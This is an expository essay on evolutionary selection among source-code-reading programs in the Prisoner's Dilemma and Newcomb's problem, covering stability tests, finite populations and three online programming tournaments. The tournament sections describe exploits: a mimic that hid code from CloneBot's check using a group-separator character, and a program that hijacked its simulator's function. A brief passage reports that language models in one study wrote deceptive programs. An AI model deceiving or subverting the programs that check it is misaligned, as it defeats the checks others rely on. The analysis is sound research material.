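DupocTrollBot cooperates with every program except DupocBot, so DefectBot scores 3 against it and DupocBot scores 0. In a few populations, this disadvantage made DupocBot extremely rare before the other programs died out. The population was still at full defection after a billion units of time in 23 of the 1,000 runs with ten programs, and in 41 runs under the other answer about proof length.

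DupocBot can still invade these populations in theory. Among DefectBots, a program with a small share x of the population needs about 1/(2x) units of time to take over, so a takeover that lasts a billion units starts from a share of about one in two billion. At that share, a real population of ordinary size would contain no DupocBots and would keep defecting unless one appeared by mutation.

In the twelve-program list, CIMCIC solves this problem. It treats the original eight programs just as DupocBot does, but DupocTrollBot cooperates with CIMCIC because it does not recognize it. CIMCIC survived alongside DupocBot in every run.

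### Choices that can change the result

Duclaux and colleagues kept their list of programs short because adding a strictly dominated program leaves the equilibria unchanged, but additions can affect which equilibrium a population reaches. The two trolls, for example, kept some populations from reaching the fully cooperative equilibria, even though they added no new survivors to those equilibria. Rerunning selection with one program added or removed is a simple way to find such effects.

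None of these lists includes CliqueBot. If it were included, populations that started with enough CliqueBots would end with CliqueBots alone, because CliqueBot is evolutionarily stable. They would still cooperate fully, but DupocBot would no longer survive in every run.

Starting shares matter most when there are rival cliques, and a simulation run from only one starting point can miss their effect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) runs selection on three types of agent whose programs were written by language models. Its simulation starts from equal shares, but the paper also maps the direction of change across the possible mixes of the three types, which would reveal any other endpoints.

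Random starting points also leave some cases untested. When every mix of eight programs is equally likely, DefectBot starts with more than half of the population in only about 8 of 1,000 draws, and practically never with 99.9%. The 1,000 populations therefore provide little evidence about how the first few conditional cooperators could establish themselves among defectors.

Random matching makes that first step especially slow. If CliqueBots meet their own kind slightly more often than chance, with an assortment r of 0.05, they grow from 0.1% of a population of DefectBots to half in about 40 units of time instead of 502. But assortment slows selection between two rival cliques, because they play each other less often. The difference between their payoffs shrinks from 2(x − y) to 2(1 − r)(x − y).

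Where individuals live can matter even if they can't read code. Nowak and May studied plain cooperators and defectors on a square grid, where each individual plays only its neighbors. With payoffs of 1.1 for mutual cooperation, 0.1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator, defectors take over if a lone defector gets 2.8, but the two types coexist if it gets 1.2. Defection strictly dominates cooperation in both games, so cooperators would die out in both under random matching.

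The replicator equation also leaves out mutation, which can make a fragile population look stable. For example, a population of 90% CooperateBots and 10% FairBots doesn't change if no DefectBot is present, because every program earns 2. But a single DefectBot would earn 2.7. To catch this, one can calculate what each missing program would earn against the final mix. *Replicator Dynamics* also gives a version of the equation that includes the chance that a parent of one type has offspring of another.

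*The evolution of cooperation through imitation* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 2007) studies players who usually copy existing strategies but occasionally try new ones. If players can recognize their opponents' behavior perfectly, the population reaches an efficient outcome in the long run. The strategies that emerge reward opponents who are likely to play the same way and punish those who are likely to play differently. When recognition is imperfect, outcomes are less efficient but improve as it becomes more accurate.

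Finally, all of these tables treat computation as free, although proof searches can be very long. Return to CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot, and suppose that FairBot pays k for its search in each match. It now earns 2 − 2d − k, which is more than CooperateBot earns only when DefectBots make up more than k of the population. All three programs earn the same when

c = 2/3 − k, d = k and f = 1/3.

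If k is 0.05, the balance is 62% CooperateBots, 5% DefectBots and 33% FairBots, but it is unstable. As with GroundedFairBot's simulation penalty, CooperateBots increase when DefectBots are rare, and DefectBots then spread, which gives FairBots the advantage again. Near the balance point, each cycle takes about 36 units of time and makes the swings about 1.8 times as large.

Eventually, FairBots fall below 2.5% of a population that is almost entirely DefectBots. They then meet each other too rarely to make up for the payoff they lose by searching, and the DefectBots take over. When searching lowers no payoffs, the same three programs always end in full cooperation as long as all three are present at the start. With even a small loss per search, almost every starting mix ends in full defection.

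## Testing whether the survivors can be displaced

Programs that survive a round of selection have beaten only the programs present at the start. A newcomer may still displace them, either directly or after a harmless mutant has spread and made the population easier to invade. CliqueBot withstands both kinds of invasion. FairBot and PrudentBot withstand only direct invasion, though FairBot usually recovers.

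### Four tests

As before, π(s, t) is what program s earns against program t. Four tests measure how secure s is when nearly everyone uses it:

1. Strict equilibrium: π(s, s) > π(m, s) for every other program m, so every rare mutant earns less than the residents.
2. Evolutionary stability, as defined in the opening section: a mutant may tie with s in that comparison, but only if π(s, m) > π(m, m).
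3. Neutral stability: the second comparison may be a tie as well. Rare mutants never gain by selection, but they can spread by neutral drift.
4. Robustness against indirect invasion: no mutant that can drift in opens the way for another mutant that gains by selection.

The fourth test is harder to pass than the third and easier than the second. It comes from work on repeated games that García and van Veelen (2018) summarize in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*. The results below for CliqueBot, FairBot and PrudentBot are derived from the payoff table and are not published theorems.

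CliqueBot passes the first test, as shown earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related measure, the invasion barrier, a population share below which any single type of mutant does worse than the residents. CliqueBot's barrier is one half. Even a mixed group of mutants that exploit each other can't earn more than 3 per match among themselves, so CliqueBots outearn all of them as long as the group makes up less than 40% of the population.

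FairBot passes the third test. It never cooperates with a defector, so no mutant earns more than 2 against it. A mutant that earns 2 must be cooperating, so FairBot earns 2 as well. No program averages more than 2 against its own copies. The same argument applies to any program that cooperates with its copies and never cooperates with a defector.

| Program | Strictest test it passes | A mutant that ties with it when rare |
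|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Strict equilibrium | None |
| FairBot, DupocBot | Neutral stability | CooperateBot |
| PrudentBot | Neutral stability | FairBot |
| DefectBot | None, though it is a Nash equilibrium | CliqueBot, which gains once it has a copy |

Tolerance and strictness conflict. A program that responds only to behavior treats a reformatted copy of itself like an exact copy, so the reformatted copy scores the same in every match and can enter the population by drift. This mutant is harmless, but CooperateBot can do damage.

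### CooperateBots among FairBots

CooperateBots can drift among FairBots because both earn 2. A rare DefectBot earns 3c, where c is the CooperateBots' share of the population, so DefectBots spread once c exceeds 2/3.

What happens next follows from two results in the previous section. If d and f are the shares of DefectBots and FairBots, f grows at the rate 2df², and the ratio u = c/f shrinks at the proportional rate d. It follows that 1/f falls at the rate 2d while ln u falls at the rate d, so

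1/f − 2 ln u

stays constant throughout the invasion. Before the DefectBots arrive and after they have gone, 1/f equals 1 + u. The quantity u − 2 ln u is therefore the same at the end as at the start. It is smallest at u = 2, the tipping point, so a population that starts above two thirds CooperateBots ends below it:

| CooperateBots before | DefectBots at their peak | CooperateBots after |
|---|---|---|
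| 70% | 0.8% | 63% |
| 80% | 18% | 45% |
| 90% | 65% | 10% |
| 99% | 99% | almost none |

The more CooperateBots have multiplied through drift, the more defection spreads and the fewer CooperateBots remain afterward. FairBots gain in every case. Once the DefectBots are gone, drift resumes, and this can happen again.

Recovery takes longest in the last row, where the replicator equation is also least reliable. In a population of 1,000, the remaining 1% of FairBots is ten programs, and chance can eliminate them.

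PrudentBots can exploit the CooperateBots before DefectBots do. PrudentBot, which defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with FairBot, earns 2 + c in this population. It gains at any c above 0, whereas DefectBot gains only when c is above 2/3. If mutation produces PrudentBots often enough, they remove the CooperateBots before any DefectBot can invade.

### How PrudentBot loses its protection

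CooperateBot can't drift into a population of PrudentBots, where it earns −1, but FairBot can, because FairBots and PrudentBots all earn 2 from each other. If a share q of the population is still PrudentBots and the rest are FairBots, a CooperateBot averages 2 − 3q, so selection against it weakens as q falls. Once no PrudentBots remain, CooperateBots can drift in, and DefectBots can follow.

Displacing PrudentBot this way takes two harmless mutants instead of one. The process is also easy to interrupt, because a PrudentBot that reappears while CooperateBots are spreading earns more than any other program. PrudentBot therefore lasts longer than FairBot when CooperateBots keep appearing.

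A stricter condition for cooperating may still leave the path open. Barasz and colleagues list as an open question how to study a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and never cooperates with a defector. Such a program would refuse to cooperate with CooperateBot. But FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so the program would cooperate with FairBot if its proof system could establish this, and CooperateBots could then drift in among the FairBots. To block every path, a program would have to check how its opponents treat exploitable programs, how they treat programs that tolerate exploitable programs, and so on.

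Some harmless mutants are hard to recognize by their behavior. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with a program if it can prove that the program cooperates with FairBot. JustBot behaves exactly as FairBot does, so no program that responds only to behavior can exploit it. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code can exploit JustBot. JustBot proves that this program cooperates with FairBot and so cooperates with it, while the program defects and gets a payoff of 3.

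If JustBots have drifted up to a share j among FairBots, this exploiter earns 2 + j when it is rare. It can spread without first reaching a minimum share, but it earns 0 against its own copies, so its success doesn't last. FairBots earn 2 against all three types throughout the invasion and eventually replace both of the others.

### The same problem in repeated games

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, another round follows each one with probability δ, and a strategy chooses each move based on the moves so far. In a population playing tit for tat, unconditional cooperators earn the same as everyone else, so their numbers can grow by chance, and unconditional defectors can then exploit them.

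Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein showed in 1984 that no pure strategy in this game is evolutionarily stable. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) goes further, showing that when δ is large enough, every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. This happens because players who always cooperate with each other never use their response to defection, so a mutant can lose that response without lowering its payoff.

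Populations leave defection by similar steps. A strategy that defects in the first round and then copies its opponent earns the same as unconditional defection. Once this copying strategy is common, a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent can invade.

To test whether this happens in practice, García and van Veelen simulated populations of finite automata, simple machines that switch between a finite number of states and play a fixed move in each. Mutations add a state, delete one, change a state's move or redirect a transition. The automata can grow to any size, so memory doesn't limit which strategies can evolve. The illustrative runs use the standard payoffs with 1 added to each, δ = 0.75 and a mutation probability of 0.0001. In these runs, populations of 512 and 1,024 cycle between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions account for over 80%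 of the departures from equilibrium in populations above 500, and up to 100% at 1,000.

García and van Veelen expect the result to hold for strategies of any sophistication, including Turing machines, because all of them still map a history of moves to a next move. CliqueBot instead responds to its opponent's text, so it detects a mutant that has lost its defenses even if nobody has ever tested them. The theorem that no strategy is stable therefore doesn't carry over to program games, although the mechanism behind it still applies to FairBot, PrudentBot and other programs whose moves depend only on what their opponents do.

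Programs also recover more easily from an invasion. With the standard payoffs and δ = 0.75, tit for tat loses the first round to each defector, so it can grow among defectors only if it makes up more than one sixth of the population. If an invasion pushes it below that share, selection eliminates it, whereas FairBot can recover from any share above zero.

### Secret handshakes and mimics

Arthur Robson's secret handshake, described in the previous section, is a signal that lets mutants recognize each other and cooperate. *Efficiency in evolutionary games* shows that it can produce cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but only temporarily, because a mimic can give the signal and then defect. Once everyone gives the signal, mimics earn more than cooperators, just as defectors do when nobody can read code, so the cooperators die out.

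Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) follow the population beyond that point in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*. After the mimics take over, mutants with a different handshake can invade, until new mimics copy that handshake too. As the probability of mutation goes to zero, the population cooperates half the time on average. With more frequent mutation, cooperation can last for long periods in their simulations.

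Cooperation generally does better in their model when mutual cooperation has a much higher payoff than mutual defection and exploiting a cooperator gains little. In some cases, though, a larger reward for exploitation raises the level of cooperation. The journal version, *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma*, uses a repeated game, and its limiting result is weaker: the population cooperates a positive fraction of the time.

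Mimics fail when other programs can read their code. CliqueBot's signal is its entire text, so a mimic that changes the line that makes it cooperate with copies no longer matches. FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, rather than a signal, and a defector can't supply that proof.

Both defenses depend on the displayed code being the code that runs, and on checking the part of it that determines the move. A program that checks only for a particular comment, or compares everything except the last line, is using a handshake that a mimic can copy.

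The same protection keeps out improvements. Robson's mutants can upset an inefficient population because they treat nonsignalers just as the residents do, but a clique defects against any mutant whose text differs from its own. Readable code therefore makes the clique whose members average only 1.6 as hard to displace as one with a better agreement.

### When complexity has a price

The ties that allow drift disappear if added complexity lowers a program's payoff. Economists have studied this mainly with automata in repeated games, where they measure complexity by the number of states.

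In *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata* (1992), Binmore and Samuelson use complexity only to break ties, after comparing payoffs against both the residents and the mutants. Only outcomes that maximize the players' total payoff then survive, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means cooperation after an opening phase. Tat-for-Tit is one machine that survives, and it uses its punishment state in its opening defection. Tit for tat uses its punishment state only after a defection, so among cooperators a simpler mutant earns the same payoff without that state.

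The results depend heavily on the order of the tie-breakers. In 2002 Oscar Volij compared complexity before comparing how residents and mutants perform against mutants, and found that only unconditional defection passed. *Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity* (1996) shows that when complexity instead lowers payoffs by a small but definite amount, Binmore and Samuelson's result fails and many levels of cooperation can be stable again.

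Van Veelen and Garcia (2012) apply the test for indirect invasion to such costs in *In and out of Equilibrium II*. With any positive cost per state, unconditional defection has an invasion barrier, but every more cooperative equilibrium can be invaded indirectly. Schlag (1993) used the replicator equation in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata* and reached a similar conclusion, that the only asymptotically stable set containing a pure strategy consists of permanent defection alone.

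Yet defection doesn't always win in van Veelen and García's simulations. When costs are small, mutants that are slightly too complicated can still drift in and allow cooperation to emerge. In the published version, van Veelen and García (2019) conclude that average cooperation can lie anywhere between zero and its level without costs, depending on the size of the costs and of the population.

For programs that read code, the effect of a fee follows from the payoff table. Suppose CliqueBot and FairBot each pay k per match, PrudentBot pays more because of its second search, and CooperateBot and DefectBot pay nothing:

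- Among PrudentBots, FairBot saves the cost of the second search, so selection now favors it.
- Among FairBots, CooperateBot earns 2 instead of 2 − k, so FairBot isn't even a Nash equilibrium.
- Among DefectBots, a lone CliqueBot earns −k, so DefectBot becomes strict. CliqueBots grow only above a share of k/2.
- Among CliqueBots, the residents earn 2 − k and everyone else at most 0, so CliqueBot stays strict for any k below 2.

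Penalties for computation therefore push a population from PrudentBot to FairBot to CooperateBot to DefectBot, but don't displace CliqueBot. A mutant can't avoid the penalty by deleting CliqueBot's comparison, because that changes its source code and the other CliqueBots stop cooperating with it. CliqueBot's penalty is also likely to be the smallest, since comparing two texts takes far less work than searching for a proof.

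One match may give a poor estimate of the costs of learning and executing a strategy. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* notes that these costs accumulate over all the environments and interactions an agent faces.

### Mutation and population size

In a finite population, even a favored program can disappear before it has spread. Suppose one program at a time reproduces, with a probability proportional to 1 plus its average payoff, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen program. The figures below are calculations from this model. With 1,000 programs:

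| Mutant | Chance |
|---|---|
| One CliqueBot or FairBot takes over from DefectBots | 3.4% |
| Twelve FairBots take over from DefectBots | 39% |
| One CooperateBot drifts past two thirds among FairBots | 0.15% |
| One DefectBot takes over from CliqueBots | practically 0 |

The first row shows that a single CliqueBot can be enough for a population to escape defection. It can leave a second copy by luck, and selection favors the CliqueBots from then on. In a population of N, its chance of taking over is roughly 1.1/√N, which falls much more slowly with N than a neutral mutant's 1/N. At a million programs, it is about 1,100 times as likely to take over as a neutral mutant.

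A fee reverses this advantage of size. If k is 0.05, selection helps CliqueBots only once they make up 2.5% of the population. Luck might produce the 25 they need in a population of 1,000, but it is much less likely to produce the 25,000 they need in a population of a million. DefectBot is therefore very hard to remove from large populations when there is a fee.

Size also affects how far CooperateBots drift, because steady mutation can protect FairBots. Suppose every program turns into a DefectBot at a small rate μ, FairBots turn into CooperateBots at a small rate ν, and running code is free. DefectBots earn about 2 − 3c less than the others, so selection and mutation balance when their share is

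d = μ/(2 − 3c).

FairBots outgrow CooperateBots at the rate d, because only CooperateBots lose to the defectors. This cancels the flow of new CooperateBots when cd = ν, which gives

c = 2ν/(μ + 3ν).

If FairBots turn into CooperateBots as often as programs turn into DefectBots, CooperateBots settle at half the population. If the first change is ten times as common as the second, they settle at 65%. Their share never reaches two thirds, so in a very large population the trickle of DefectBots prevents the outbreak that could occur without them.

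Small populations lack this protection. With 1,000 programs and a μ of 0.0001, a new DefectBot appears only about once in ten generations and usually dies out quickly. Most of the time there are no defectors to hold the CooperateBots back, so their numbers can drift past the tipping point. García and van Veelen simulated populations of similar size with the same mutation probability.

The kinds of mutants matter as much as their number. A random edit is probably much more likely to break a proof search than to create one, so FairBots will turn into simpler programs more often than DefectBots turn into FairBots. A population that loses all its FairBots could then defect for a very long time, even though a single new one would have a fair chance of taking over. García and van Veelen similarly expect that in repeated games, how players explore new strategies affects cooperation more than how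 sophisticated the strategies are.

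## Tournaments of submitted programs

When people write the programs, they guess what others will submit, make mistakes and sometimes cheat. In three online contests, people submitted programs that could read and run their opponents' source code. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) reports the first, held on the forum LessWrong. The LessWrong user lsusr ran the second, *The Darwin Game* (2020). Isaac King ran the third, *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, on the prediction market site Manifold.

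| | LessWrong, 2013 | Darwin Game, 2020 | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base game | Prisoner's Dilemma, played once | Division game, 100 turns | Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated 1 to 100 times |
| Programs | 21 | 54, including the organizer's own | 42 |
| Opponents | Every other program once | Random, copies included | Every program once, itself included |
| Winner | Most points | Largest share of the population | Most points |

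### A field that rewarded defection

In both Prisoner's Dilemma contests, each player received 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector received 3 and the cooperator 0. Cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1, as it does with the standard payoffs, but raised the other player's by only 2.

Margaret Sy won the 2013 tournament with 39 points from 20 matches. If everyone had cooperated, every entrant would have scored 40. Her program ignored its opponent's code and defected at random 80% of the time. The programs in second and third place also ignored their opponents' code and cooperated half the time.

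A single run is a poor guide to which programs were best. Three people submitted CooperateBots that behaved identically, and they scored 24, 26 and 28. A commenter therefore reran the tournament 100 times. These are the average scores of six programs that paid no attention to their opponents, along with selbram's, which was meant to respond to its opponents but defected in every match of the original run:

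| Program | Chance of cooperating | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| selbram's | about 0% | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy's | 20% | 35.0 |
| The random programs that had come second and third | 50% | 32.0 and 32.5 |
| The three CooperateBots | 100% | 26.1 each |

Acting at random was therefore no advantage in itself, and the less these programs cooperated, the higher they scored. An average of 26.1 means that about 13 of 20 opponents cooperated with a CooperateBot, and 36.2 means that about 8 of 20 cooperated with selbram's defector. With these payoffs, cooperating scores 2u on average and defecting scores 1 + 2v, where u and v are again the chances that the opponent cooperates with a cooperator and with a defector. Cooperating is better only if u − v exceeds one half, and here it was about 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25. Many entrants had tried to write conditional cooperators, but the field as a whole did too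 little to reward cooperation or punish defection.

Quinn's program came first in the reruns, with 37.1 points. It cooperated with CooperateBots and defected against everything else. The contest rules included a sample entry that cooperates with any program that would cooperate with a CooperateBot, and several entrants used similar tests. Quinn's program could pass such a test and then defect. On average, about two more opponents cooperated with it than with selbram's program, which was worth 4 points. It gave up 3 points by cooperating with the three CooperateBots.

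Of PrudentBot's two tests, only the first, which checks what the opponent does against PrudentBot itself, would have exposed this trick. The second checks how the opponent treats DefectBot, and Quinn's program would have passed it by defecting.

### Mistakes in reading code

Entrants who wrote elaborate programs mostly prepared for other elaborate programs. BloodyShrimp's program checked whether an opponent's code changed in length between simulations, but this mainly caught programs that ran simple tests. Quinn's simple program cooperated with CooperateBots, which always cooperate, only because Quinn hoped to trick opponents that tested for this, and Quinn was surprised to meet three real CooperateBots. Four of the 21 entries acted at random, and simulating such an opponent shows only what it did in that simulation.

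Some programs failed for more mundane reasons. nshepperd's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other code, because its replacement for the language's `eval` function did not accept an optional argument. HonoreDB found bugs shortly before the deadline and removed most of their program's logic. Another entrant noticed that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but submitted it anyway. Several people blamed the choice of Scheme, a programming language few of them knew well.

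The scoring also gave entrants a reason to make opponents fail. Each program had 10 seconds to answer. Quinn's program waited 9 seconds before defecting, so a program that simulated it more than once could run out of time. Quinn still got 1 point from such a match, but the opponent got 0 instead of 1. Lowering an opponent's score gains a player nothing in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but here it could help an entrant win the prize of half a bitcoin, then worth about $50, which the organizer offered only to the top scorer.

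Each person could submit only one program, entrants could not copy each other's code, and no program played itself. A CliqueBot, which cooperates only with copies of itself, would therefore have defected in every match. The contest tested how well programs performed against different programs, but it could not test the advantage that copies have in an evolving population.

### Eight clones and a mimic

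The Darwin Game did include copies, starting with 100 of each program. On each turn, two programs chose whole numbers from 0 to 5. If the numbers added up to 5 or less, each program scored its own number; otherwise both scored 0. Two programs could do best by playing 2 and 3 and swapping numbers each turn, for an average of 2.5 points each. Each program's share of the points in one round became its share of the population in the next.

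Two copies of the same program automatically received 2.5 each per turn, so every program began as its own clique. Suppose two different programs lose an average of ε per turn while they work out who should play 3. A program with share x then averages 2.5 − ε(1 − x), which is ε(x − y) more than a program with share y. This difference has the same form as the 2(x − y) between rival cliques, so an early lead tends to grow. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose program came third, explained the result in much the same way.

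Mowshowitz had described an earlier game in which a group of players agreed to cooperate with each other and attack everyone else. One member then exploited both sides. Vanilla_cabs, an entrant in 2020, proposed a program called CloneBot that would enforce such an agreement by checking its opponent's code. Each member could add a private section, but it would run only from round 90, by which time the members expected the clones to have eliminated everyone else. Ten people pledged to take part, and eight submitted clones.

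The clones also needed a way to decide which of them would start with 3. *Explanation of my strategy and thought process in chronological order*, a comment by the entrant Taleuntum, includes the code for this. Each clone checks whether its private section comes before its opponent's in alphabetical order. It then adds the difference in length between the sections to the round number, and uses whether the total is odd or even to decide which clone starts with 3. The clones get opposite results from the alphabetical check but agree on whether the total is odd or even, so exactly one starts with 3 and they lose no turns.

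Multicore joined the group intending to betray it, and spent more than eight hours looking for a flaw in CloneBot's check. CloneBot split the code into lines with a standard Python function that treats the group separator, a rarely used character, as the end of a line, although the Python interpreter does not. Multicore put this character in place of the ordinary line breaks after a comment. The check therefore received the expected lines, while Python treated them all as one comment, skipped them and ran Multicore's own code.

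Comparing the complete texts, as CliqueBot does, would have caught this. CloneBot was vulnerable because it ignored some differences, to allow private sections and to handle the different ways computers mark the end of a line.

Unlike the mimics that break up Robson's secret handshakes, this one kept cooperating with the clones it had deceived, so it lost nothing in those matches. It gained its advantage against outsiders. The clones grew steadily more aggressive toward them, while the mimic kept cooperating with willing outsiders and exploited the simplest programs. Multicore had also persuaded two people who didn't have time to write their own entries to submit programs that would give the mimic extra points.

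The closing post of *The Darwin Game* reports that the mimic took the lead between rounds 21 and 40 and eventually made up the entire population. The clones died out before round 90, so their private sections never ran. A short program came second. It copied its opponent's last move whenever the two numbers had added up to 5, and otherwise randomized to find a pattern.

This was the third run of the game, because lsusr had found errors in the software for the first two. In one of the earlier runs, the clones rose from about 15% of the population to over half by round 10, and Taleuntum's clone won. In the other, which left out one entry, *The Darwin Game* reports that the mimic again outlasted the clones. The set of programs was almost the same each time, so whether the recognizers won outright or lost depended on errors in the software.

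### The danger of running an opponent

On a real computer, an opponent's code can interfere with the program simulating it, whereas the theory of simulation treats running an opponent as a way to get information. *The Darwin Game* describes how an entrant called Measure exploited this. Zack M. Davis had published AbstractSpyTreeBot, a program that simulated its opponents. When AbstractSpyTreeBot ran Measure's program, the latter searched the computer's record of active functions, found the one belonging to its simulator, and replaced it with a function that always played 0. Measure's program could then play 5 every turn and win 500 to 0.

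This affected only a small proportion of matches, since just one entry had the weakness, but the fear of such attacks had a wider effect. Multicore simulated only programs whose code had at most two opening parentheses, a sign that they were too simple to hide anything, and in the end only the two helpers qualified. Taleuntum gave up on a simulator because of the time limit and the risk of disqualification, then falsely told the other clone authors that he had submitted a program that would crash simulators. One of them said afterward that he might have submitted a simulator if not for this lie.

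Mowshowitz's program used no random numbers and did not load its opponent's code, so that opponents that simulated other programs could run it safely and find a way to cooperate. A predictable program cannot surprise its opponent, but cautious opponents may cooperate with it.

A simulator, also written by Multicore, won the Manifold contest. It predicted its opponent's move on the current turn, then the opponent's next two moves if Multicore's program defected twice. If the three moves were cooperate, defect, defect, it played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected. Like PrudentBot, it therefore cooperated only with opponents that would punish defection, and it exploited CooperateBots. To stop opponents from detecting the simulation, it included its own version of the contest's function for running code. The whole program fit within the 240-character limit.

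The winner scored 85.5, slightly more than the 84 that each program would have earned if all had cooperated. Tit for tat scored 66 and came tenth, DefectBot scored 57, and CooperateBot came last with 42. Unlike in the 2013 tournament, enough programs punished defectors that conditional cooperation did better than constant defection. Repeated play helped, because a program could retaliate without understanding its opponent's code.

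Several entries cooperated only with programs that had particular identification numbers, and four of them happened to favor the winner. Multicore calculated that removing points gained this way would not change the order of the top five. The second-place program, by Benjamin Cosman, relied on a list of prepared responses to particular opponents, which was possible because most entries were public before the deadline.

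Almost a third of the 62 submissions did not count in the results, even though the programs were short. King excluded eight before the start, mostly because they changed variables outside their own code. He removed another 12 as they failed during play: eight had syntax errors, three returned something other than 0 or 1, and one broke the rules when it simulated a particular opponent.

None of the entries that the organizers and entrants describe searched for proofs, so these contests did not test FairBot's and PrudentBot's methods. The closest was nshepperd's 2013 program, a variation on PrudentBot that ran its opponents instead of proving anything about them. A commenter on that tournament suggested that authors could submit claims about their own programs, with proofs for the contest software to check. Opponents could then rely on those claims without searching for proofs or interpreting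 unfamiliar code.

The entrants were also far from independent. They discussed strategies in public before submitting, and this shaped what they wrote. One person tested the strategies proposed in the 2013 discussion, found that CooperateBot did well against them, and submitted it, but the actual field was quite different. Multicore wrote the winning programs both in 2020 and on Manifold, so those two wins may reflect Multicore's skill as much as the merits of mimicry or simulation.

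### Programs written by language models

Language models can write and inspect far more programs than volunteers have time for. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner first tested how well leading models could predict what a program would do and classify its strategy. Many entrants in 2013 had found these skills hard to build into their programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the models submit programs in two-player games over repeated rounds in which each model could revise its program.

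The models wrote programs that maximized their own payoffs, programs that cooperated and programs that deceived. Deception also appeared among people who knew each other from a forum. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tracked how the programs' mechanisms changed from round to round, and compared the types' evolutionary fitness in the three-type simulation mentioned earlier. That simulation copies each type in proportion to its payoff, which only changes how common the type is, whereas an author who responds to defeat can write a new program.

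A method called Digital Red Queen puts more weight on producing new programs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 440*, describes how it evolves programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other by overwriting instructions. Measure's attack on its simulator was a cheat in the Darwin Game, but such attacks are how programs win Core War. Each new program faces the champions of all previous rounds, which helps keep the search from cycling through the same strategies, and the method keeps a variety of programs in each round. The 2013 winner never faced a test of this kind. Commenters expected it to lose a second tournament, because entrants would now know to detect random programs and defect against them.

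## Selection in Newcomb's problem

In the tournaments, opponents could read each other's source code. In Newcomb's problem, only the predictor reads the other side's code, and she has no payoff. The puzzle becomes a selection model if every program in a population faces her, takes one box or both, and leaves offspring in proportion to its winnings.

### What one-boxers gain

Suppose the predictor is right with probability a, whichever choice a program makes. A one-boxer finds the million when she is right. A two-boxer finds it only when she is wrong, but always gets the extra 1,000:

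one-boxer: 1,000,000a
two-boxer: 1,000,000(1 − a) + 1,000.

One-boxers earn more when the predictor's accuracy a is above 0.5005. At an accuracy of 0.9, they average 900,000 and two-boxers average 101,000, so the ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers grows 8.9-fold in each generation. If one-boxers start at 1% of the population, they make up 8%, 45% and 88% of it after one, two and three generations.

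These payoffs don't depend on how common each type is. A lone one-boxer has its full advantage from the start because it needs only the predictor, whereas the first CliqueBot among DefectBots has no advantage until there are other CliqueBots to cooperate with.

Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, built an evolutionary model with two populations, in which predictors randomly meet the people whose choices they predict. Some of these people take their own predictability into account when they calculate expected utility, and they take one box. The others ignore it and take both. If predictors can observe which type they face, evolution favors the one-boxers. Albert and Heiner add a causal analysis to show that this result needs no unusual assumptions about causation. The model leaves open what predictors look at to identify a person's type.

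### Reading the program or reading a marker

One-boxing survives selection when the predictor reads or runs the program itself. If a mutant in a population of one-boxers takes both boxes, the predictor detects the change 90% of the time, so the mutant averages 101,000 while the one-boxers average 900,000. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives working code for environments that predict learning agents by running them. The environment trains its own copy of the agent as the real agent is trained, then runs the copy to find out what the agent would do in circumstances that never occurred.

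Now suppose the predictor reads only a program's header. She has noticed that programs with a certain header, inherited from a common ancestor, take one box, so she fills the opaque box for every program with that header. If a mutation changes a program's last line to "take both" but leaves the header alone, the mutant earns 1,001,000 while its relatives earn 1,000,000.

With an advantage of 0.1%, two-boxers need about 4,600 generations to go from 1% of the family to half, and by then the header predicts no better than a coin toss. If the predictor still fills every box, two-boxers take over and everyone still gets a full box. If she stops relying on the header and leaves every box empty, two-boxers earn 1,000 and the remaining one-boxers earn nothing, so the one-boxers leave no offspring. The header has the same weakness as Robson's secret handshake, because a mutant can keep the signal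 without the behavior it used to indicate.

A family's past record works like a header if the predictor judges all members by what most of them have done. A record of each program's parent is harder to exploit. The first mutant still collects 1,001,000, but its offspring earn only 1,000 each, because their parent took both boxes and the predictor therefore leaves their opaque boxes empty.

One-boxing can also survive if the predictor inspects code only occasionally. Suppose she reads the code perfectly in a fraction g of cases and goes by the header in the rest. A two-boxing mutant gains 1,000 and loses g × 1,000,000 on average, so one-boxing is stable if she inspects more than one program in a thousand. In general, one-boxing survives if switching to two boxes lowers a program's own chance of a full box by more than 0.001. Sjölander used the same threshold for a whole population that switches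 theories. The predictor's overall accuracy doesn't show whether this condition is met. In a family with 1% two-boxers, a predictor who uses only the header is right 99% of the time, but the two-boxers still spread.

Philosophers also use this distinction to decide what a person should do. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, rejects the common complaint that Newcomb's problem is science fiction. He argues that a predictor with present-day means could use statistical patterns in people's characteristics and histories to predict accurately enough for the evidential theory to recommend one box. Neal himself recommends taking both boxes in such cases, but only one when prediction is nearly perfect, which he argues would require simulating the participant's thoughts.

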